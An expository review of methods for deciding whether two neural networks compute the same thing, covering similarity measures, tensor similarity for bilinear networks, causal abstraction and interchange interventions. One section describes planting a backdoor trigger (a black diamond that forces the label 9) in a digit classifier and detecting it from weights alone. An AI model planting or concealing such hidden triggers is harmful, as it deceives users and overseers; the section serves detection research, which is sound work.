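Grant offers a possible explanation using an imaginary network whose state has three components. The first counts the items shown, and the second counts the responses given. The third has no effect on the network's answers but, by Grant's formula, must equal the sum of the other two. After five items and two responses, the state is (5, 2, 7). Three responses remain, but no component holds a 3. A linear map can calculate it as $2 \times 5 - 7$, write it where the target keeps its item count, and set the target's response count to zero. The target then finishes correctly, but the stitch has calculated the 3 partly from a component that the source never uses. Training on transfers within each network may rule out such a map, because it discards information that those transfers must preserve. Grant does not prove that this is what happened in the trained networks.

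The first and second views give very different scores for two-layer transformers. Grant compared the hidden states of transformers trained from different seeds. RSA gave 0.78 and CKA gave 0.96, but Model Alignment Search gave only 0.087. At the embeddings, the vectors that stand for each symbol before any processing, Model Alignment Search gave 0.961 and RSA gave a lower score. The transfer at the embeddings concerned only whether a symbol raises, lowers or doesn't change the count, so the exact distances between the vectors mattered little.

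The transformers may all count in the same way despite the score of 0.087. Earlier work had found that they don't carry a count forward but recompute the answer from the whole sequence at each step, so replacing the state at one step has little effect. Grant describes a variant that swaps the states at every step up to a chosen point, which makes transfer possible for networks of this kind. The low score shows that a single state is not interchangeable in these transformers, but it doesn't settle whether a larger part is.

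Choosing what to transfer also lets researchers compare one quantity at a time, which they can't do with a single RSA score for a whole layer. Grant trained other recurrent networks on strings of additions and subtractions, which require tracking both the running total and the number of operations remaining. The count from the multi-object networks transferred well to and from the number of remaining operations, but less well to and from the running total. Restricting the running total to the range that the two quantities shared narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Grant takes this as a sign that the networks represent numbers differently for arithmetic than for counting. Each task had only two seeds, so the finding may not extend far beyond these networks.

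Unlike the measures of arrangement, these methods require overwriting activations, which is seldom possible in a brain. Grant imitated this limit by treating one of two networks as open to recording only, and fitted a rotation that brought the other network's activations as close as possible to recordings with the right count. Swaps into the recording-only network then succeeded little more often than with the weakest method in the comparison, so a close match between activations is a poor guide to whether a swap will work. Training on the accessible network's behaviour while also pulling swapped states towards suitable recordings recovered much of the lost accuracy. Grant still had to make swaps into the recording-only network to confirm this, and accepts that a real brain would need stimulation for this step.

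Grant also warns that the method does not guarantee that the replaced coordinates hold only relevant information. Some of the transferred activity may be irrelevant but happen to help.

### The same function on every input

An interchange test can only cover the inputs that the experimenter tries. This is a serious gap when someone may have planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the output only when a particular trigger appears. A network with a backdoor and one without can agree on every ordinary input. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, therefore want a measure that uses no data, ignores weight changes that don't alter the network's function, and is practical to compute for large networks. They argue that no measure seems to meet all three requirements for today's standard networks, so they change the networks.

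Their networks multiply where ordinary ones apply a function such as ReLU. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit takes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them together. With the constant 1 added to the inputs, so that $\tilde x = (1, x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one output of the layer is

$$f(x) = \sum_h D_h\,(L_h \cdot \tilde x)(R_h \cdot \tilde x) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\tilde x_i \tilde x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \sum_h D_h L_{hi} R_{hj}.$$

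Here $L_h$ and $R_h$ are the two sets of incoming weights of unit $h$, and $D_h$ is its outgoing weight. The output is a polynomial of degree 2, and the matrix $A$ contains its coefficients. Stacking layers raises the degree, and the coefficients then form a tensor, an array with more than two indices. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also turn attention, the part of a transformer that uses information from earlier words, into a polynomial. They replace its usual step for weighting the words with a product of two simpler patterns.

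Different coefficient arrays can still give the same function. Suppose one unit computes $x_1 \times x_2$ and another computes $x_2 \times x_1$. The first unit's matrix has a 1 in the row for $x_1$ and the column for $x_2$, while the second's has the 1 in the mirrored position. The cosine between the two matrices is 0, although the units compute the same function. Comparing the raw weights gives a cosine of 1/3. Symmetrisation fixes this by averaging each entry with its mirror image. Both matrices then have ½ in both positions, and the cosine is 1. For higher degrees, symmetrisation averages over all orderings of the input indices.

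Tensor similarity is the cosine between the symmetrised arrays,

$$\operatorname{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\langle A^{\mathrm{sym}}, B^{\mathrm{sym}}\rangle}{\lVert A^{\mathrm{sym}}\rVert\,\lVert B^{\mathrm{sym}}\rVert},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the results. A cosine equals 1 only when one array is a positive multiple of the other. Every polynomial of a given degree has exactly one symmetric array. The similarity therefore equals 1 exactly when the two functions agree on every input up to a positive factor.

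Allowing for the factor loosens the definition slightly, because two classifiers count as the same even if one's outputs are double the other's. Doubling all the outputs leaves a classifier's top choice unchanged but can make it more confident. With two classes and outputs of 1 and 0, the usual conversion to probabilities gives the first class 73%. With outputs of 2 and 0, it gives 88%.

Whether two functions behave the same can depend on which inputs are compared, as XOR again shows. The polynomials $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ and $x_1(1-x_2) + x_2(1-x_1)$ both give the right answer on all four binary inputs. But on (2, 0) they give 4 and 2, and their tensor similarity is only 0.58.

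In their experiments, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used a weighted version of the cosine. It equals the average product of the two networks' outputs when the inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution, scaled so that a perfect match is 1. They computed this average from the weights, without sampling any inputs. For the two XOR polynomials, the weighted cosine is 0.47.

### Finding a hidden trigger

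In the main test, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer bilinear network to read digits in photographs of house numbers. They then continued training on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the upper-right corner and the label 9. Afterwards, the network classified 96% of images with the diamond as a 9, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%.

They saved copies of the network before and after this change and measured the similarity of every pair. For each measure, they then calculated a contrast, which is the average similarity between copies from the same period minus the average similarity between copies from different periods. A contrast of zero would mean that the measure did not detect the change.

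| What the measure compared | Contrast |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Outputs on images with the diamond gave the clearest contrast, but that comparison requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity did best among the measures that do not. Each digit has its own array of coefficients, so one can compare all ten digits separately to see which has changed most.

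The lead over raw weights, 0.24 against 0.15, is modest. All the copies came from the same training run, where reordered units are unlikely to cause much trouble and raw weights are most useful. The contrast also measures how much changed, without identifying the diamond as the cause. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say they demonstrated detecting changes more thoroughly than tracing them to particular components.

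A second experiment gives better evidence that the measure responds to whether a network knows a digit. The network first learned the digits 0 to 4, then one more digit at each stage until it knew all ten. After a control stage with the same data, the researchers removed 9 from the training set, so that the network forgot it, and later put 9 back. The array for digit 9 grouped the network that had forgotten 9 with the networks from before 9 was introduced, and placed both at right angles to the networks that knew the digit. CKA computed on the outputs showed a weaker and more ambiguous pattern. A similar pattern appeared when the researchers isolated the change due to learning 9 in a network with a different random seed and compared the original run with that change, a comparison for which raw weights would be a poor basis.

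They also trained a two-layer language model with about 2.9 million parameters and compared 101 copies saved during training. The other measures mostly separated the earliest copies from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several distinct periods. How well the model had learned common word sequences also kept changing through most of training, but this only loosely supports the particular periods that tensor similarity showed.

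### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee does not cover standard networks, because ReLU, its smoother variants and ordinary attention are not polynomials. For now, then, the method cannot show that two commercial language models compute the same function. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that networks built from multiplications can perform about as well as standard ones, and argue that such networks are useful test beds even if nobody adopts them at scale.

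The guarantee is weaker for deep networks, even polynomial ones. Symmetrising the whole array of a deep network would take too much computation, so the researchers symmetrise each layer in turn, which removes only some of the redundancy. One network might square $x_1$ and $x_2$ and then multiply the results, while another multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then squares the product. Both compute $x_1^2 x_2^2$, but the layer-by-layer calculation gives them a similarity of 0 because their first layers have no coefficients in common. With this method, a score of 1 still means that two deep networks compute the same function up to a factor, but a low score does not show that their functions differ.

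It is also unclear which inputs "every input" should include. The weight given to each input affects every score below 1, as the 0.58 and 0.47 for the same pair of polynomials show, but it does not affect a score of 1 as long as no input is left out. Normally distributed noise does not resemble a house number or a sentence. In another experiment, a network learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. That task has only 12,769 possible inputs, each a list of 226 numbers with two ones and 224 zeros. The weighted cosine averages over lists of arbitrary values, almost none of which represent a pair of numbers. Tensor similarity kept changing after the network had reached perfect accuracy on the pairs held back for testing. Some of that change was real, since the training loss was still falling, but the measure also includes differences on inputs that could never occur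 in the task.

Sensitivity to strange inputs is useful when looking for hidden triggers, but unhelpful when testing whether two language models process English similarly. For that test, the cosine can be weighted towards realistic inputs, but the result then depends again on the choice of inputs, as in any comparison based on data.

### When agreement on a dataset hides a different mechanism

Relying on a dataset is also risky when researchers replace part of a network with something easier to interpret, such as a transcoder. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, with a penalty that keeps most of its units inactive at any one time. If its predictions are accurate, researchers may treat its units as an explanation of how the original layer works.

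Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can go wrong with a layer whose mechanism is completely known. The layer replaces each number in a list by its absolute value, using two units for each position:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random lists that are partly zeros learns these same units. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one list, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed an extra unit that responds to this list and outputs all of it, and the units for the first three positions changed so that they did not activate on it. The transcoder had memorised the list, whereas the original layer treats it like any other.

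This happens because training penalises active units, and the original mechanism needs three of them for the repeated list, whereas the memorising mechanism needs only one. Olah found that memorisation depended on the frequency of the list multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

In a hand-built example with three positions and no negative numbers, the replacement has the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which adds its value to all three outputs. The first output also receives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3)$, and the other two receive the corresponding terms. The replacement matches the original exactly on (1, 1, 1) and on any list with a single non-zero number between 0 and 1. If the dataset contains only these lists, comparing outputs on it will not reveal a difference. But for (1, 1, 0), the original gives (1, 1, 0) and the replacement gives (½, ½, 0).

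Comparing the functions on every input would catch this. Olah proposes a check that takes less computation, which compares both the outputs and how they respond to tiny changes in the inputs. In the original layer, changing the first number affects only the first output. On the repeated list, the memorising unit makes each of the first three numbers affect all three outputs. When Olah penalised such differences during training, the memorising unit disappeared, though some of the remaining units still did not quite match the original ones. The check covers the data points and their immediate surroundings, so it is stricter than agreement on a dataset but weaker than agreement on every input. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims. That caution applies mainly to the remedy, since the example is enough to prove that a replacement can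 fit its training data and still use a different mechanism.

### Do the steps matter if the outputs never differ?

The memorising transcoder can be detected because its behaviour differs on some input. A harder case for the second view is a pair of networks that give the same output on every input but compute it in different steps. Olah mentions sorting algorithms, which all produce the same ordered list. The two ways of computing $x_1^2 x_2^2$ are a smaller example. A step-by-step explanation of the network that squares first would be wrong for the network that multiplies first.

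Defenders of the view can reply that steps with no effect on the output do not matter. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues make this a requirement by asking that the score stay the same whether one neuron implements a mechanism or many neurons across several layers share it. Ignoring such steps is right for some purposes, because if two networks agree on every possible input, neither can contain a hidden trigger that the other lacks, and people who only use the networks will never notice a difference.

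The reply is weaker when people intend to alter the networks. Suppose an engineer wants the output to stop depending on $x_1$ but still to vary with $x_2$. In the network that squares first, fixing the unit for $x_1^2$ at 1 makes the output $x_2^2$. In the network that multiplies first, the only hidden value is the product $x_1 x_2$, and fixing it makes the output constant. The two skull-drawing networks of Kumar and colleagues differed in a similar way. If behaviour includes how the output responds when someone changes a step inside the network, and not only what the unaltered network outputs, then two networks can compute the same function on every input and still behave differently.

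## Third view: the same algorithm

On the third view, two networks compute the same thing if one algorithm correctly describes the inner steps of both. Under it, the two networks for $x_1^2 x_2^2$ compute different things, because an algorithm that squares first and then multiplies describes only one of them.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) explains why researchers look for an algorithm in a network. Anyone who has the network's weights can already account for every output as a long series of additions and multiplications, but that doesn't help people understand the network. A list of inputs and outputs leaves out the steps. An algorithm gives more detail than the list and less than the arithmetic, but it is hard to tell a correct algorithm from a plausible one that doesn't describe what happens inside the network.

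### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. A network's variables are its activations, and an algorithm's variables are quantities such as a running total. Intervening on a variable means setting its value directly instead of using its rule. The variables that depend on it are then recomputed from the new value.

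Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when interventions on the network match interventions on the algorithm. An alignment map $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map $\omega$ translates interventions. The algorithm $H$ abstracts the network $L$ if

$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

for every permitted intervention $i$, where $L_i$ is the state that the network reaches after the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

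*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates the test with a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$.

1. Propose an algorithm and choose one of its variables. Here the algorithm computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$, and the variable is $S$.
2. Choose a location in the network, such as a group of units in one layer, that might hold $S$.
3. Work out what the algorithm predicts. On the base input (1, 2, 3) it normally gives 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), $S$ is 9. Setting $S$ to 9 while the algorithm runs on the base input gives 9 + 3 = 12.
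4. Run the network on the source input and record the activations at the chosen location. Then run it on the base input, overwrite the activations there with the recorded ones, and let the network finish.
5. Count the trial as a success if the network outputs 12.

Step 4 is an interchange intervention. It uses only activations that the network produces on real inputs, so the algorithm always specifies what the swapped activations should mean.

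A single successful swap proves little. The table shows a network's output after the swap for different quantities the location might hold, assuming the rest of the network adds whatever is missing.

| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| $x$ | 9 | 9 |
| $x + y$ | 12 | 13 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 16 |
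| $x + z$ | 12 | 15 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 19 |

With (4, 5, 6) as the source, a network passes the test for $x + y$ whichever two digits it adds first, because each source digit exceeds its base digit by 3. With (4, 6, 9) as the source, the output differs depending on which two digits are added first. Proving that the algorithm abstracts the network requires the equality to hold for every ordered pair of inputs, and three-digit inputs give a million such pairs. The network must also pass the corresponding test for a location that holds $z$.

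Researchers also use probes, small classifiers trained to predict a quantity such as $x + y$ from the activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses that quantity, whereas an interchange intervention changes the output as predicted only if later layers use the swapped activations.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks seldom pass every trial, so researchers report the proportion that they pass. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs, each with a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, interchange intervention accuracy is

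$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,s)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[L_{\text{swap from }s}(b) = H_{\text{swap from }s}(b)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an accuracy of 100% means that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower accuracy measures how closely it does so. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, also treats the score as a matter of degree and credits distributed alignment search with making such tests practical on large language models.

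The score needs a baseline because a location that the network does not use can still pass some trials. In the addition task, such a location passes whenever the source and base inputs have the same $x + y$, which happens in 6.7% of all pairs. In a task with yes-or-no answers, it can pass half the trials or more.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the addition test on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10, $x$, $y$ and $z$, without error. They tried seven algorithms, each with one inner variable that was either a single number, the sum of two numbers, or the sum of all three. At each layer, they used distributed alignment search to look for 256 directions in the activations that could carry the variable. The three numbers had separate locations up to layer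 4, and by layer 11 only the full sum remained. Between those layers, the algorithms for $x + y$ and for $z$ alone fitted better than the others that described a partial step, but none of them fitted perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues think GPT-2 tends to compute $x + y$ because it processes its input from left to right and has no access to $z$ while processing $y$.

The algorithm for the full sum, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, scored 100% at every layer. It goes from the inputs to the answer in one step, so its perfect score shows only that the swapped directions carry everything that determines the output. Any two networks that add correctly share this algorithm, so a shared algorithm is informative only if it has intermediate steps that could have been wrong.

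Pîslar and colleagues also ask whether a score of 70% means that an algorithm is mostly right or completely misleading. The problem is worse when comparing two networks, because if each passes 70% of the same trials, the overlap may be as small as 40% of the trials. To address this, they assign different inputs to different algorithms, and assign inputs that no algorithm fits to the trivial model. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, one such combination described 88% of the inputs without a failed trial, while each of its component algorithms did so for less than half.

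Geiger, Lu and colleagues looked for the same algorithm in two networks. Both networks were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, using sentences with phrases such as "every" and "not every". The algorithm compares matching phrases and combines the results in a tree. A network based on BERT, an early language model, partly followed this structure, while a simpler recurrent network showed no sign of it. But the BERT network answered 88% of the test questions correctly and the recurrent network only 46%, so comparing their outputs would have been enough to tell them apart.

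### What it takes to implement a computation

Philosophers have asked a similar question about brains and other physical systems. An early answer was that a system implements a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that the transitions match. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this condition is trivial to meet. David Chalmers proposed a stricter condition, which requires the system to have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those in the program.

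*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to define this mirroring precisely. Under its principle of "No Computation without Abstraction", a system implements an algorithm only if two steps lead from the system to the algorithm. The first step, translation, rewrites the system in new variables without losing information, as a rotation of the activations does. The second step groups the new variables so that each group stands for one variable of the algorithm, and ignores the rest. The result must satisfy the condition for causal abstraction.

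Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm uses the variables $B_1$ and $B_2$ to record whether the first and second pairs match, and answers yes if the two variables are equal. Geiger, Harding and Icard build a small ReLU network that implements this algorithm. For the first pair, the network has the units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, the same two as XOR network A, and $B_1$ is 1 exactly when their activations are equal. In another network, which had learned the task through training, researchers found no group of units that acted as $B_1$ or $B_2$, but they found both variables after rotating a hidden layer.

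Part of the case for this principle concerns what it means for an internal state to represent a fact. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt an account on which a state represents a fact if it carries information about the fact, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. $B_2$ meets all three conditions. Setting it to 0 when the second pair matches makes the system give the wrong answer.

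Their principle states only a necessary condition, and another example shows how permissive it is. In a second circuit, a variable $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing later uses it. Another variable, $D_2$, computes the whole answer from all four objects in one step, and the output copies $D_2$. One can define $B_1$ as $D_1$, and $B_2$ as 1 exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. This translation loses no information and turns the circuit into the algorithm above, even though the circuit does not seem to compare the second pair separately. The interventions become strange, however, because setting $B_1$ to 0 requires fixing $D_1$ and also rewiring $D_2$ so that it computes whether the second pair differs. A later proof also shows that, with no limit on translations and under mild conditions, every network implements every algorithm for its task.

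Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that the right limit depends on what the explanation is for. They are inclined to accept even a strange translation if someone cares only about one fixed set of inputs and outputs, because it shows how to control the system. Usually, though, people want to predict behaviour on new inputs. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also solve it with arrows, as long as the state that means "match" for faces also means "match" for arrows. A translation that doesn't reflect how the system works gives no reason to expect this.

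Huang and colleagues used linear translations to find variables inside language models. These variables helped predict how the models would handle altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite this as one reason to prefer linear translations, but they expect the right restriction on translations to differ between brains and artificial networks. So two networks may count as implementing the same algorithm for one range of inputs but not for a wider one.

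### Equivalence without an explicit algorithm

The tests described so far need an algorithm to start from, and nobody can write one down for a task as complex as predicting the next word of a text. Sun and Toneva (ICLR 2026) avoid this problem by asking whether two networks share an interpretation, their term for an algorithm at a chosen level of detail, without having to specify it.

On this view, a network implements an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes it. Two interpretations are equivalent if the same networks implement both. For example, "add $x$ to $y$, then add $z$" and "add $y$ to $x$, then add $z$" are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

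The sets may coincide only approximately, so Sun and Toneva measure the gap between them with the Hausdorff distance. Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the sets of implementations of interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$, and let $d(F, G)$ be a distance between the internal activations of implementations $F$ and $G$ on the task's inputs. Then

$$d_{\mathrm{interp}}(A_1, A_2) = \max\Big(\sup_{F \in I_1}\,\inf_{G \in I_2} d(F,G),\;\; \sup_{G \in I_2}\,\inf_{F \in I_1} d(F,G)\Big).$$

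The distance between the two sets is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other. If the implementations were points on a line, the sets {0, 1} and {0, 1, 5} would be 4 apart, since the nearest neighbour of 5 is 1. A single implementation with no close counterpart can therefore make the distance large. Two interpretations are equivalent to within $\varepsilon$ if the distance between their sets is less than $\varepsilon$.

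Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a procedure called Congruity, which compares samples from the two sets.

1. Make two implementations from each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Run all four on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
3. Take one implementation from the first network. Score 1 if its activations are at least as close to those of its partner as to those of an implementation from the second network, and 0 otherwise.
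4. Do the same starting from the second network.
5. Repeat with new samples, and average the scores from steps 3 and 4 separately to get $p_1$ and $p_2$.
6. Calculate $1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$.

If both networks have the same set of implementations and the samples come from it in the same way, a partner and an outsider are equally likely to be closer. Both averages are then about ½, and Congruity is 1. If partners are always closer, both averages are 1 and Congruity is 0.

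The formula also gives 1 when $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$, which can happen with two very different sets. For example, all implementations of one interpretation might lie near the centre of a high-dimensional sphere, with those of the other scattered over its surface. The central points are always closer to one another than to the surface points. Two surface points are typically about 1.4 radii apart, but each is only about one radius from the central points, so it is closer to them than to other surface points. Congruity is then about 1, although the sets do not overlap. Reporting $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately would reveal the difference between the sets.

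### Six algorithms for one task

Sun and Toneva first tried Congruity on the 600 networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They knew which algorithm each of these networks used. One of the four sorting algorithms checks that neighbouring numbers in the sorted list always differ by the same amount, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate there. One of the two counting algorithms replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and looks for duplicates.

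The researchers wrote each algorithm in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be converted into transformers. For each algorithm, they then trained 100 new transformers to respond to interventions as the converted program did. The new transformers had 2 to 6 layers and 32 to 2,048 units per layer position, so networks with the same algorithm could differ greatly in size.

Networks that shared an algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it separated the two families almost completely and gave intermediate scores within the sorting family. The 0.43 is the average of a four-by-four block of comparisons. If this block includes each algorithm's comparison with itself, and those comparisons scored close to 1, congruity between different sorting algorithms averaged only about 0.24.

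This is good evidence that Congruity can recover a known difference in algorithm despite large differences in size. It doesn't independently support the third view, because Sun and Toneva used matching interventions to decide which networks shared an algorithm. The algorithms also differ slightly in what they compute. Taken literally, the check for equal differences accepts a list of ten threes, since every difference is zero, but one of the other sorting algorithms rejects it. Comparing outputs on every possible list would therefore also distinguish those two.

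### GPT-2, Pythia and parts of speech

The test on the sentences about John and Mary used trained language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found some attention heads (components that move information between words) unimportant for the task. In each model, Sun and Toneva replaced the outputs of these heads with the outputs the same heads produce on a sentence with the names swapped. This gave 10 implementations per model, which they compared on 200 sentences.

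The similarity scores reported earlier, which were high within the GPT-2 and Pythia families and low between them, are average congruities. Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small, which Sun and Toneva cannot explain. The two families also differ in their training data and design, so the low score between them could partly reflect differences unrelated to the algorithm. A stronger test would compare models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same algorithm.

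A third experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word or punctuation mark in ordinary text with how it names a word's part of speech after a few examples. Congruity between the two tasks was 0.48 overall. It was clearly higher when the next item was a closing bracket or quotation mark, or sentence-ending punctuation, which Sun and Toneva expected to depend mostly on grammar. For articles and prepositions, it was no different from the overall figure.

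No earlier analysis had established the right answer here, so the results are suggestive at best. The overall score of 0.48 for two quite different tasks is also higher than the 0.43 among the sorting algorithms. Scores from different experiments don't seem to share a scale, so a threshold chosen in one can't simply be reused in another.

### The assumptions behind Congruity

Altering parts thought to be unimportant gives implementations of the same algorithm only if those parts are in fact unimportant. Sun and Toneva point out that this is easier to check than finding the smallest set of parts that performs the task. But a sample made from one trained model may cover only a small part of the set of implementations. They prove a bound on how many alterations are enough to estimate the spread of the whole set. If 100 regions cover the set and the alterations reach each region equally often,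 the bound is about 760 alterations for 95% confidence, while the language-model test used 10 per model.

Congruity also depends on the strength of the alterations. If they barely change the activations, an altered copy will always be closer to its partner than to any other network, and even two networks with the same algorithm will have a congruity of 0. If they change the activations so much that the original differences hardly matter, unrelated networks can score close to 1.

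The second assumption is about how to measure closeness. Sun and Toneva fit the best linear map from one network's activations to the other's, do the same in reverse, and take the larger error. Two networks that hold the same quantity in codes related only by a nonlinear map will look different. Linear maps can also hide a difference in steps. For example, they can convert a layer that holds $(x + y, y, z)$ into one that holds $(x, y, y + z)$ and back, although the first network has added $x$ and $y$ and the second $y$ and $z$. Sun and Toneva limit how much their maps can stretch the activations, which rules out some of these conversions but not all.

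They offer two theorems to connect linear closeness with interpretive equivalence. One gives an upper limit on $d_{\mathrm{interp}}$, but the limit includes the widths of both sets of implementations. Two identical sets of width 1 have a true distance of 0, yet the theorem guarantees only that it is no more than 2 plus some further terms. The other theorem gives the lower limit

$$d_{\mathrm{interp}} \ge \frac{d_{\mathrm{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip} + 1},$$

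where $d_{\mathrm{repr}}$ is the linear distance between the two networks' activations and $\Delta$ limits the difference between their outputs. Each $\delta$ limits the error in translating a network's layers linearly into its output and back, and $\mathrm{Lip}$ measures how strongly a change in the network's parts can affect the recorded activations.

Under the same conditions, however, one can translate the first network's layers into its output, treat that as the second network's output, and translate it into the second network's layers. The total error is at most $\delta_1 + \Delta + \delta_2$, by one of Sun and Toneva's lemmas. So $d_{\mathrm{repr}}$ never exceeds the amount subtracted from it, and the lower limit is never above zero. The theorem therefore can't show that two interpretations differ, and the evidence that linear distance tracks differences in algorithm comes from the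 experiments.

The last assumption is a fixed level of description. In an appendix, Sun and Toneva show that without one, having the same algorithm would mean no more than having the same outputs. XOR networks A and B, for example, have the same outputs on the four binary inputs. At the coarsest level, the same one-step description, from input to answer, fits both. A and B are also both abstractions of a third network that runs them side by side and averages their outputs. And if each network has a part that does nothing, there is a one-to-one translation between them that respects interventions, because the idle part can store everything about the other network.

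At the other extreme, if the interpretation is the complete network and only one alignment is allowed, the interpretation has a single implementation, so nothing with different internal workings can be equivalent to the network. Congruity has no explicit setting for the level. Sun and Toneva say the alterations in step 1 determine it, because anything an experimenter is willing to alter counts as irrelevant to the algorithm. They add that researchers have written surprisingly little about how to choose these alterations.

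## How an experiment can count for or against a definition

All three views leave choices to the experimenter, such as which similarity measure to use, which inputs to include and how finely to describe an algorithm. One could therefore object that experiments can't test definitions, because people choose definitions rather than discover them. If one researcher says two networks perform the same computation when their CKA exceeds 0.9, and another says so only when they share an algorithm, the two researchers are using the same phrase in different ways. Experiments can measure the CKA and perhaps identify the algorithm, but they can't determine what the phrase should mean.

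The objection is right that no measurement can make a definition false. A measurement can still show that a definition is a bad choice, provided that three premises hold:

1. Researchers adopt a definition of sameness for the inferences it permits. Once they have found that two networks are the same, they conclude that an explanation of one also holds for the other, or that an edit that works in one will work in the other.
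2. Whether such an inference succeeds is a fact about the networks, whatever anyone means by "the same".
3. When the inferences fail, researchers can tell whether the definition is to blame.

The two networks for $x_1^2 x_2^2$, for example, give the same output on every input, but an edit to the inner steps of one may have no counterpart in the other. Someone who wants to edit networks therefore has a reason to prefer a definition that requires more than equal outputs.

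### What people want from a definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague concept with an exact one "explication". He judged a replacement by four criteria, each a matter of degree, according to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap. The replacement should be exact, resemble the old concept, be fruitful in further research, and be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

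A definition can resemble the everyday concept less closely if it is more fruitful. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales, but biologists excluded them because the narrower concept was more useful. If an animal is a fish in the narrower sense, one can infer that it almost certainly has gills. Facts about whales made the old grouping a poor one, without showing that the word had always meant something different.

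The Encyclopedia adds that, on this approach, no replacement is the "correct" one. The objection is right about that, but experiments can still be relevant, because how fruitful a replacement is depends on how the world is.

The philosopher Peter Strawson complained that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Someone who wants to know whether two minds can share a meaning, as Laakso and Cottrell did, may not care which edits carry over between networks. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, and that they disappear once stated precisely. This is a strong claim, but the case for testing definitions doesn't depend on it. The first premise only has to be true of people who use the verdict, for example by applying an analysis of a small model to a large one. If someone draws no further conclusion from calling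 two networks the same, no experiment can count against their definition.

### Judging success without a perfect criterion

Checking whether an edit carries over is fairly simple, because one can make the edit and look at the outputs. It is harder to check whether an explanation carries over, because that requires a standard for correct explanations, and the three views of sameness suggest different ones.

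Psychologists had a similar problem with tests of traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. If the scores also correlate at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, then ambition becomes an unlikely explanation. Together, these results support the anxiety interpretation, even though each is only indirect evidence.

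Cronbach and Meehl use the word "construct" for a trait that a test is supposed to measure. They argue that the best construct is the one that supports the most inferences most directly, and that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct.'"

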